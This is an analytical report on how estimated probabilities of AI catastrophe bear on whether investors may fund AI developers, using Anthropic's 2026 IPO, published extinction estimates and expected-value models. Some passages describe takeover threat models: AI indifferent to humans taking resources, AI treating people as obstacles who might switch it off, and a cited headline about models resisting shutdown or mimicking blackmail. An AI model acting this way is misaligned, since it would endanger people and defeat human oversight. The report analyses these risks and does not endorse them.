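# How the Probability of AI Catastrophe Limits the Permissible Funding of AI Developers

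## The question, the money and the published probabilities

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market debut, and a private share sale brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic had warned in its prospectus, filed on October 26, that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

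Many people who finance such companies, or are considering it, think an outcome of this kind is possible, and some think it likely. The question for them is how probable a catastrophe must be before it becomes wrong to help pay for the work that might cause it. In this report, superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. A catastrophe is AI causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A developer is a company trying to build the most capable AI systems, and a funder is anyone who supplies a developer with capital or holds its shares or debt. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, given their evidence.

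The prospectus is weak evidence of how probable Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is. Companies going public have to disclose what could go wrong, and disclosure limits their liability for securities fraud, Hindustan Times reported, citing John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the warning too mild, since existential risk comes up only briefly in a document written to sound as much as possible like a normal company's. The prospectus does establish that buyers were warned. They could read that the concern exists even "within our organization" and that the harm from one incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). They could also read that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop,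 validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

### Society, the developer and the funder

People arguing about this money often treat three questions as one: whether society should build superintelligence, whether a particular developer may build it, and whether a particular funder may pay that developer. These questions can have different answers. When society decides, it can change everyone's conduct, so the decision depends on the total benefit and the total risk. A developer has to take its rivals' conduct as given, and may argue that its withdrawal would only give the lead to a more careless developer. A funder has to ask what its money changes and whether paying for someone else's dangerous project is wrong in itself.

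In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone. These positions are consistent, because one can hold that society should go slower and that Anthropic may keep pace until it does. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, rejects the claim that Anthropic may keep pace. He told Channel 4 News that the prospect of China getting there first was not a convincing reason to carry on. Neither view settles whether a pension saver should hold the shares. A saver might think that Anthropic acts wrongly but that owning a small stake in it is not wrong, or might think the company justified and still refuse to own it, as some people who accept that their country needs an army will not invest in arms makers.

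Whether Anthropic's shares are a good investment doesn't settle any of the moral questions. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital co-led Anthropic's last private funding round, defended the listing by saying "The market knows how to price risk", as Hindustan Times reported. That may be true of lawsuits and lost customers, but it cannot be true of extinction. An investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond compares what each would pay. Both would pay nothing after human extinction, so its probability doesn't affect the comparison, whether it is 1% or 40%. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called the purchase "both perverse and sensible" for this reason. A high share price is therefore no sign that buyers think extinction unlikely. Shareholders can also lose no more than they paid, while the harm would fall on people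 who bought nothing.

### Why indifference is enough

A superintelligence could destroy people without hating them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for this, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that almost any large goal takes land, energy and matter, and that people are made of useful matter and depend on much more of it around them. An AI that gives their survival no weight has no reason to leave them what they need. Hinton described a second route to Channel 4 News, in which the AI comes to see people "as an obstacle to getting what it wanted", for instance because they might try to switch it off.

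A developer's good intentions do not rule this out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term misalignment for AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and attributes it to the difficulty of specifying objectives and to training that produces unexpected behavior.

For a funder, a catastrophe caused by a hostile superintelligence is much the same as one caused by an indifferent superintelligence. The loss is equally large and permanent, and the funder's money has contributed to it in the same way. Indifference is more likely, though, because it is much easier to leave people out of an AI's goals by mistake than to give it goals that single them out. A funder who dismisses malevolent machines as science fiction has therefore dismissed only the less likely case. Some futures could also be worse than extinction. Although a hostile AI seems the most obvious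 cause of such a future, Grey and Segerie point out that vast suffering could also come about because an efficient solution happened to involve it.

### What each form of funding gives a developer

Primary funding goes to the developer itself. In a secondary purchase, the buyer acquires existing shares from another holder, and the developer receives nothing directly. Anthropic's offering included both. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Before fees, Anthropic received about $79.3 billion and the founders about $1.9 billion.

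Until the listing, most of Anthropic's outside capital came from private investors. Money paid for shares in a young private company is usually called venture capital, though the sums had long been larger than that term suggests. A single round in May 2026 raised $65 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The company never has to repay this money, and it can commit to large purchases of computing power well before revenue covers them. By June 30 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi took from the prospectus. The founders have kept control as the company issued new shares, because a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many other shares exist.

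A lender provides money that the developer must repay with interest. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) reports that AI-related companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds so far in 2026, more than four times the previous year's pace. Large cloud companies did much of that borrowing. Amodei has said that Anthropic would like to use debt in future. The company has already issued convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

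Computing contracts are harder to classify. The developer is a customer, but the supplier builds data centers relying on the developer's promise to pay over many years, so it takes on some of a lender's risk. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Some suppliers also buy shares. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The seven investors in the 2026 private sale all make chips or run data centers. When invested money returns to the investor as revenue, the headline sum overstates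 how much the developer can spend freely.

The recipient of a grant doesn't have to repay it or give the donor a share of the profits. OpenAI ran on donations in its first years as a nonprofit, but grants are now tiny compared with the other sums.

Once shares trade on an exchange, nearly every purchase is secondary. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened on November 19 paid another investor. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the price fell below $83 over the following days, but this did not change how much cash the company had. Such trades affect the developer only through its share price and the terms on which it can raise money later. Index funds, which hold every company on a list in proportion to its size, mostly buy shares this way. The analytics firm Intropic expects them to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic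 valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their customers seldom choose to own these shares. Marta Khomyn, the finance lecturer who wrote the CNA commentary, estimates that about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on AI's success.

### The published probabilities

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people several differently worded questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one wording and compares them with answers from an audience at Harvard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the result for another and quotes Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on their own estimates. The forecasters' figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022,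 which included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, appears in Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Hinton's comes from a list of such estimates on Wikipedia, which also includes two researchers at the extremes, Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

| Who | Event | Condition or deadline | Answer |
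|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | If AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | If development is "unimpeded" | Mean 50.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
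| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction through loss of control | None | 50% |
| Yann LeCun | Existential catastrophe | None | Under 0.01% |
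| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Existential catastrophe | None | Over 95% |

Most of these figures lie between about 1% and 50%, the range this report calls "moderate credence". Hardly any two of them are answers to the same question, so they disagree less than they seem to, and their differences are less informative.

The estimates differ partly because of who answered. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this self-selection among the likely reasons for its high numbers, along with changed wording and two years of progress in AI. The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. A funder who regards every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean. Hinton has also given a figure of 10–20%, which takes into account the views of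 less worried colleagues. Some critics give no number. Those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. Their objection concerns priorities and does not imply any particular probability.

The published probabilities also refer to different events. Nolan describes Amodei's 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's original words would also cover a disaster from which civilization recovered. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if it does not allow recovery. Bengio's "catastrophic" could mean either. According to The Business Times, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November 2026 that for most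 of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This claim only ranks causes of death, so it could be true at a probability well under half, since no other single cause has to account for more than about a quarter.

Conditions and deadlines matter most, and a small calculation shows how much. Take one forecaster with one consistent set of beliefs. She thinks it 50% likely that someone builds superintelligence this century, and 20% likely that superintelligence, once built, causes a catastrophe. She gives a certain company a one-in-five chance of being the builder, thinks all the developers equally dangerous, and ignores the risk from weaker AI. Then:

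- the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence is built is 20%
- the probability of catastrophe this century is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%
- the probability of catastrophe this century from this company is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

She could truthfully give a reporter any of the three. Someone who compared her 2% with another forecaster's 20% would see a tenfold disagreement where there might be none. A deadline also changes what an estimate means, so Hubinger's 10% within ten years is more alarming than 10% with no deadline.

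The 20% is the relevant figure for a society deciding whether to build superintelligence. A developer needs to compare it with the risk if a rival built the system instead. A funder needs to know how much the money changes the probability, and none of the published figures measures this. Even the 2% is too high an estimate of that change, because if the company disappeared, another might build much the same thing.

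### Two ways of using a probability

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bus driver can save each of forty passengers ten minutes by taking a mountain road that slightly raises the chance of a crash that kills them all. The gain is 400 minutes. If each passenger has forty years left to live, a crash would take away about 840 million minutes of life. The expected loss is 84 minutes if the additional risk is one in ten million, so the mountain road has the higher expected value, but at one in a million the expected loss is 840 minutes and the usual road is better. The two roads have equal expected value at an additional risk of about one in 2.1 million. For AI, the break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which building superintelligence and not building it have equal expected value.

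A side constraint is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, even when doing so would have better results. Someone who accepts a side constraint against imposing risks on people may hold that the driver must not take passengers who bought tickets for the valley road over the mountain without asking them, even when the risk is one in ten million and the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. On this view, the time saved does not make up for gambling with other people's lives. The rule cannot forbid every risk, though, since the bus could also crash in the valley, so its defenders have to say which risks it forbids and how large they must be.

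## What probability of catastrophe society could accept on expected value

Suppose that one body could decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence, and that it wanted the option with the higher expected value. It would have to put a value on three futures. Let S be the value of a future in which people build superintelligence and it goes well, N the value of a future without it, and C the value of a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building has an expected value of (1 − p) × S + p × C, and not building has the value N. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

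p = (S − N) ÷ (S − C)

The break-even probability of catastrophe is the value that success would add to the ordinary future, divided by the difference in value between success and catastrophe. If success is worth 100, the ordinary future 80 and a catastrophe 0, the break-even probability is 20%, and at any higher risk society does better not to build.

Most of these calculations set the value of a catastrophe at zero. The formula then reduces to 1 − N ÷ S, so the answer depends only on how many times as good the successful future is as the ordinary one. Society could accept a risk of 50% if the successful future is twice as good, and just under 5% if it is 5% better. Published answers range from about 0.001% to more than 97%, and much of that range comes from disagreement about how much a longer or richer life is worth.

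### Longer lives

The highest estimates of an acceptable probability of catastrophe come from counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice being made. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine changes radically, everyone else alive now will die within decades. He therefore argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette.

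An average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence goes well, it will produce medicine that keeps everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). The break-even probability is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97.1%. If each of those years were also twice as good as a year now, it would be 98.6%. But even a superintelligence might be unable to stop aging. If people gained only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33.3%.

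The 97% also depends on there being no other way to get the medicine. If ordinary research would eventually give people alive today 700 years, the figure would fall to 50%. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone immediately. If an AI took permanent control but let people live out their natural lives, C would equal N, and existing people would lose no years. Bostrom writes that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, since it might well not kill everyone. If it instead kept people in misery bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the break-even probability would be 49%.

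Bostrom does not recommend running a 97% risk, although the heading over these results is "Acceptable AI-risk". He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a reader took 97% to be a level of risk that Bostrom found acceptable, Bostrom replied that this description could be highly misleading, because the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk.

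Bostrom's later models add some factors that the simple one omits, and discounting makes the largest difference. Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. The 40 years shrink to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33, so the break-even probability drops from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, it would be 72%. Bostrom then assumes that extra years are worth less as lives get longer, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. With the rate of diminishing returns that health economists typically find, the 72% drops to about 61%.

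### The option of waiting

Society can also build superintelligence later, when it may be safer. Bostrom models this by assuming that each year safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, while one in forty people dies of other causes.

Say research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait takes 5 percentage points off it, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is 10%, a year's wait takes off only 1 point, and waiting costs more lives than it saves. In general, existing people do best to launch once the risk has fallen to

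(d − e) ÷ (d + r)

where d is the yearly death rate now (1 ÷ 40), e is the death rate after a success (1 ÷ 1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe shrinks. With no safety progress this gives the familiar 97%. With progress of 1% a year the launch should come at a risk of 69%, with 10% at about 19%, and with 50% at about 3%. A person who accepts every one of Bostrom's assumptions about medicine should thus still refuse to launch at 50% if a few years' work would make the system much safer.

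The best waits are mostly short. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%. A long wait isn't worthwhile if progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or if it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. But discounting lengthens some waits a great deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years with 3% discounting.

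Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a full system exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it to help them. If so, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan relies on someone being able to stop at the right moment. He acknowledges that competition makes it hard for a developer to pause alone, and that a pause by governments could push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. The best launch date also differs between people, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain more from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

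### Greater wealth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and how much risk that justifies depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society can stop using it at any point and keep what it has gained. To weigh survival against wealth, Jones uses estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person.

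One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Society should accept that risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, so it should continue if a year of life is worth six. As people get richer, however, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

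Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. A 1% annual risk over that period gives a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast returns diminish, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of 2%. The answers fall so steeply because any coefficient above 1 limits how high well-being can rise. If life today has a value of 6, then in Jones's model even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7 with a coefficient of 2,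 and to 6.5 with a coefficient of 3. In the latter case society would be risking 6 to gain at most 0.5, which is worthwhile only if catastrophe is very unlikely.

Even if utility is logarithmic, the one-in-three figure depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If the AI carries a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not use it at all. Jones made up both rates to illustrate the trade-off, so the figure is not evidence that a one-in-three risk is reasonable for any real system.

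In his second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts the AI, rather than a risk every year, and consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The break-even probability of catastrophe is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise the last two only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

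Longer lives raise the break-even probabilities much further. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the break-even probability is 29% with a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Extra years of life are the same kind of benefit as the years a catastrophe would take away, and the ceiling on the value of wealth does not apply to them. With Bostrom's 1,400 years in place of 200, Jones's formula gives about 50%, or 93% without discounting. The gap between the economist's 2% and the philosopher's 97% therefore depends mostly on whether AI would greatly extend lives and whether distant years count in full.

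Jones values an average American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years' consumption. This figure excludes any value people place on later generations.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far lower limits. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for an AI that takes over running the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45% risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but the results table and discussion give 0.28%.) With a coefficient of 2, it is about 0.001%, or one in 87,000.

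These last two figures are surprisingly low, given that Jones gets 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and much slower growth. They are low because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point for the value of life. They measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum at which life has no value, and their published cut-offs follow only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, people would then already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so successful AI could add almost nothing. A year of life would also be worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones's figure, based on estimates of the value of American lives, is six. Using six in their formula, with their growth, discounting and risk aversion unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, so the 0.28% figure is weak support for the claim that society should accept almost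 no risk.

They also consider an AI that causes extinction later. The planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. People who think their descendants' lives matter as much as their own will see this as a reason to reject the discount rate. If the extinction risk instead grows steadily with consumption, the planner should never build the AI.

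Their estimates of what safety is worth hold up better. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption in this future grows by 30% a year, giving up that share leaves people only about seven years behind. With Jones's value for a year of life, the share is still about 80%. A planner who would take a 45% risk rather than never build the AI would accept a delay of several years to remove a 10% risk.

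### Future generations

In the calculations so far, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones points out that many people disagree. If a tenth die, the survivors can have children and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction. An impersonal view accounts for this by also counting the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent.

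The number of such lives could be enormous. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This is true only if the expected number of future lives is at least ten million billion, which is more than a million for every person now alive.

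The break-even probability depends on how much of the large future humanity would lose by not building superintelligence now, because these numbers may appear in both S and N. If people would reach that future later anyway, they would lose very little. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years and that rushing would bring it a century closer. The gain is one ten-millionth of the total, so the break-even probability is 0.00001%. By the same arithmetic, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is the best-known argument of this kind. Bostrom now summarizes it as showing that, from the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

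But if humanity would never reach that future without superintelligence, N is small compared with S, and the impersonal view permits a very high risk. Other threats to human survival also raise the limit. Growiec and Prettner quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points and all other threats about 7. If waiting until 2100 would make superintelligence perfectly safe, and superintelligence would end all the other threats, launching now would be better only at a risk below about 7%.

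The two views differ most over the harm done by a year's delay. For people alive today, it means a one-in-forty chance of dying before the launch. On the impersonal view, the main harm is the chance that something else destroys humanity during the year, which is about 0.1% if Ord is right. With safety progress of 10% a year, the impersonal view supports launching at a risk of about 1%, compared with 19% on the person-affecting view. Starting from a risk of 20%, this means waiting 29 years on the impersonal view and eight months on the person-affecting view.

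Jones finds that giving more weight to the future does not always favor caution. If AI brings infinite wealth without lengthening lives, discounting the future less lowers the break-even probability from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2, and the figure falls to zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the break-even probability from 30% to 91%. This is because births continue at the same rate in his model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, which adds a vast number of future people for a planner who counts them. The limit is 50% in a simpler case, where the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long. Both results assume that a society that refuses the gamble never obtains the longer lives in any other way or at any later date. Someone who expects it to obtain them within a few centuries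 should not rely on the 91% figure.

### The answers side by side

The 44%, 19% and 1% in the table follow from the formulas above, and the other figures come directly from the sources. The third column gives the break-even probability of catastrophe or, where society can wait, the risk at which it should launch.

| Calculation | What success brings | Limit | Assumption behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
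| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97.1% | Every year counts in full, however distant |
| Bostrom | 60 years instead of 40 | 33.3% | Medicine does not stop aging |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 1,400 years instead of 40 | 44% | Distant years count for less |
| Bostrom, with waiting | 1,400 years instead of 40 | 19% | Research removes 10% of the risk each year |
| Jones, coefficient near 1 | 10% growth instead of 2% | 35% | Each doubling of wealth is worth the same |
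| Jones, coefficient of 2 | 10% growth instead of 2% | 4.9% | Wealth can add at most a sixth to the value of life today |
| Jones, coefficient of 3 | 10% growth instead of 2% | 1.9% | Wealth can add at most a twelfth |
| Jones, coefficient of 3 | The same growth, and 200 years of life instead of 100 | 26.5% | AI halves the death rate |
| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 1 | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | 45% | Well-being has no ceiling |
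| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 1.5 | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | 0.28% | People already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being |
| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 2 | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | 0.001% | People already have 99.998% of it |
| Impersonal view, with waiting | A very long future | About 1% | A year's delay costs a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes |

For someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether to want society to build it depends mainly on whether it would greatly lengthen lives and how fast the risk would fall with time. If it would only make people richer, 20% is too high at any coefficient of 2 or more. If safety research removed 10% of the risk each year, she should favor a delay of some months even on Bostrom's assumptions, and a delay of decades if she cares about future generations as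 much as her own. If research removed only 1% a year, Bostrom's assumptions would favor launching at once. She should accept a 20% risk immediately only if superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, safety progress is slow, and she has little concern for people not yet born.

### Whether existing people's years are the right thing to count

Häggström objects to two restrictions in Bostrom's analysis. First, it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's own earlier work did much to make central to thinking about existential risk. Bostrom states this limitation openly, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause". He expects people to remember the case for speed, and if they object to it, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Second, the analysis counts people's well-being but ignores most of their other preferences, such as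 a wish for humanity to continue. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

Bostrom answered similar objections from readers in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. But it may be one component of a better view, and he thinks it useful to work out what each component implies. He granted that people care about their children, which favors delay, but added that they also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. He said the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view, which he has left for possible future work. He also doubted that governments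 care much about the distant future, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on managing nuclear waste or preventing climate change.

One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic argued that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any elected politician would call it a terrible catastrophe. Yet universal infertility would not reduce the sum of existing people's life-years. This is a strong reason not to treat that sum as a complete account of what society should want, and Bostrom does not claim that it is one.

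Adding people's concern for humanity's survival would lower the 97%, but by less than Häggström suggests. This concern makes C negative in the formula, because a catastrophe becomes worse than death. If each person regarded human extinction as equivalent to losing another 100 good years, the break-even probability would still be 91%. For it to fall to 10%, each would have to regard extinction as equivalent to losing more than 12,000 years. People who object to a 10% risk therefore probably have reasons beyond a concern for posterity. They may doubt that their thousandth extra year would be worth as much as their first, as Bostrom's sum assumes, or think that nobody is entitled to gamble with everyone's lives, however good the odds.

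## How much one funder's money changes the risk

A break-even probability can tell a society whether to build superintelligence, but a funder who refuses to invest leaves the developer and most of the risk in place. Her expected-value question is about the marginal risk, the change in the probability of catastrophe that her own decision causes:

marginal risk = amount × unreplaced share × change in risk per extra dollar

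The unreplaced share is the fraction of the funder's money that other funders would not have supplied if she hadn't. The last factor is how much one more dollar for the developer raises the probability of catastrophe.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An investor puts $10 million into a developer. If she had refused, others would have supplied $9 million of it, so the unreplaced share is a tenth and she adds $1 million to what the developer can spend. Suppose that the risk rises by one percentage point for every extra $10 billion. Her $1 million then raises it by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, or one in a million. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths, although the investment will very probably kill nobody.

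Now suppose she buys existing shares from another holder, and only 0.1% of her money adds to the developer's funding. That adds $10,000, which raises the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, or 80 expected deaths.

The formula does not include the funder's credence in a catastrophe, but that credence limits the last factor. Someone who thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe has to set that factor at zero. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that the risk is over 95% has to think that money can add at most five percentage points, though it might bring the catastrophe sooner. Between these extremes, a funder's estimate of the total risk is a poor guide to how much her money adds. An investor who puts the risk at 50% adds none if others would replace every dollar she withheld, while one who puts it at 5% may add a lot by rescuing a developer that was about to close.

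One percentage point per $10 billion is probably too high for the largest developers. At that rate, the more than $100 billion that Anthropic raised in November would add over ten points if no other money would have replaced it. The $466 billion of bonds that AI-related companies have issued this year would add another 47. Most published probabilities are too low to include increases of that size. At a tenth of the rate, the expected losses in the two examples are 800 and 8 deaths. These figures exclude future generations. If humanity can expect ten million billion future lives, as Bostrom's 2013 claim requires, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is an expected loss of ten billion lives.

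### Setting the risk against faster AI

The same money may bring the benefits of AI sooner. Suppose that superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well and would then prevent nearly all of the world's 170,000 deaths a day. Each day sooner that it arrives saves 136,000 expected lives, whereas each added percentage point of risk causes 80 million expected deaths. An extra $10 billion that adds a point of risk therefore has to bring superintelligence about 19 months closer to save as many expected lives as it takes. If the money brings superintelligence only one month closer, the investor who adds $1 million saves about 400 expected lives and causes 8,000 expected deaths.

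Bostrom's model is more favorable to her. It assumes a one-in-forty yearly chance of dying, about three times the actual death rate, and on that assumption six months would be enough.

An investment's benefits and harms both scale with its size and with the share of it that other investors would not have replaced. If $10 million does more harm than good through its effect on AI, so does $10, and so does $10 million that other investors would mostly have replaced. But replacement makes the net harm smaller, so other considerations can outweigh it, above all the investor's own profit, which does not shrink when someone else would have invested in her place.

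Even so, the effect must be very small for an ordinary profit to outweigh it. Jones values an American life at $10 million. If every life in the world counts for a tenth of that, the 80 expected deaths from the secondary purchase amount to a loss of $80 million, eight times what the investor paid. The unreplaced share or the risk per dollar would have to be 160 times smaller for the loss to fall to 5% of her investment. The benefits of faster AI might cancel some or all of this loss, but a low unreplaced share doesn't by itself make the purchase harmless.

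### Whether refusing shares raises a company's costs

An investor who refuses to buy a company's existing shares may still raise its cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding it. When some investors refuse the shares, the price has to fall a little before others will hold them. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and some projects that were barely worth funding no longer are.

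Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated the size of this effect. Their formula uses the fraction of capital whose owners avoid certain companies, the fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' stocks move with the rest of the market. If the two groups of stocks rise and fall together, other investors lose little by holding more of one and less of the other, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them. In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. With these figures, the formula gives a 0.44 basis point (0.0044 percentage point) rise in the cost of capital, or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of new capital. Over 80% of the market would have to take part for the effect to be significant.

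Berk and van Binsbergen also tested this on companies that entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows, and found little effect on share prices or the cost of capital.

The effect could be larger for AI. The formula's low figure depends on the avoided shares being a good substitute for the rest of the market, and a single developer's shares can behave very differently from those of a quarter of all firms. If Khomyn is right that about 44% of an S&P 500 fund already depends on AI's success, investors may also be reluctant to take on more of that risk.

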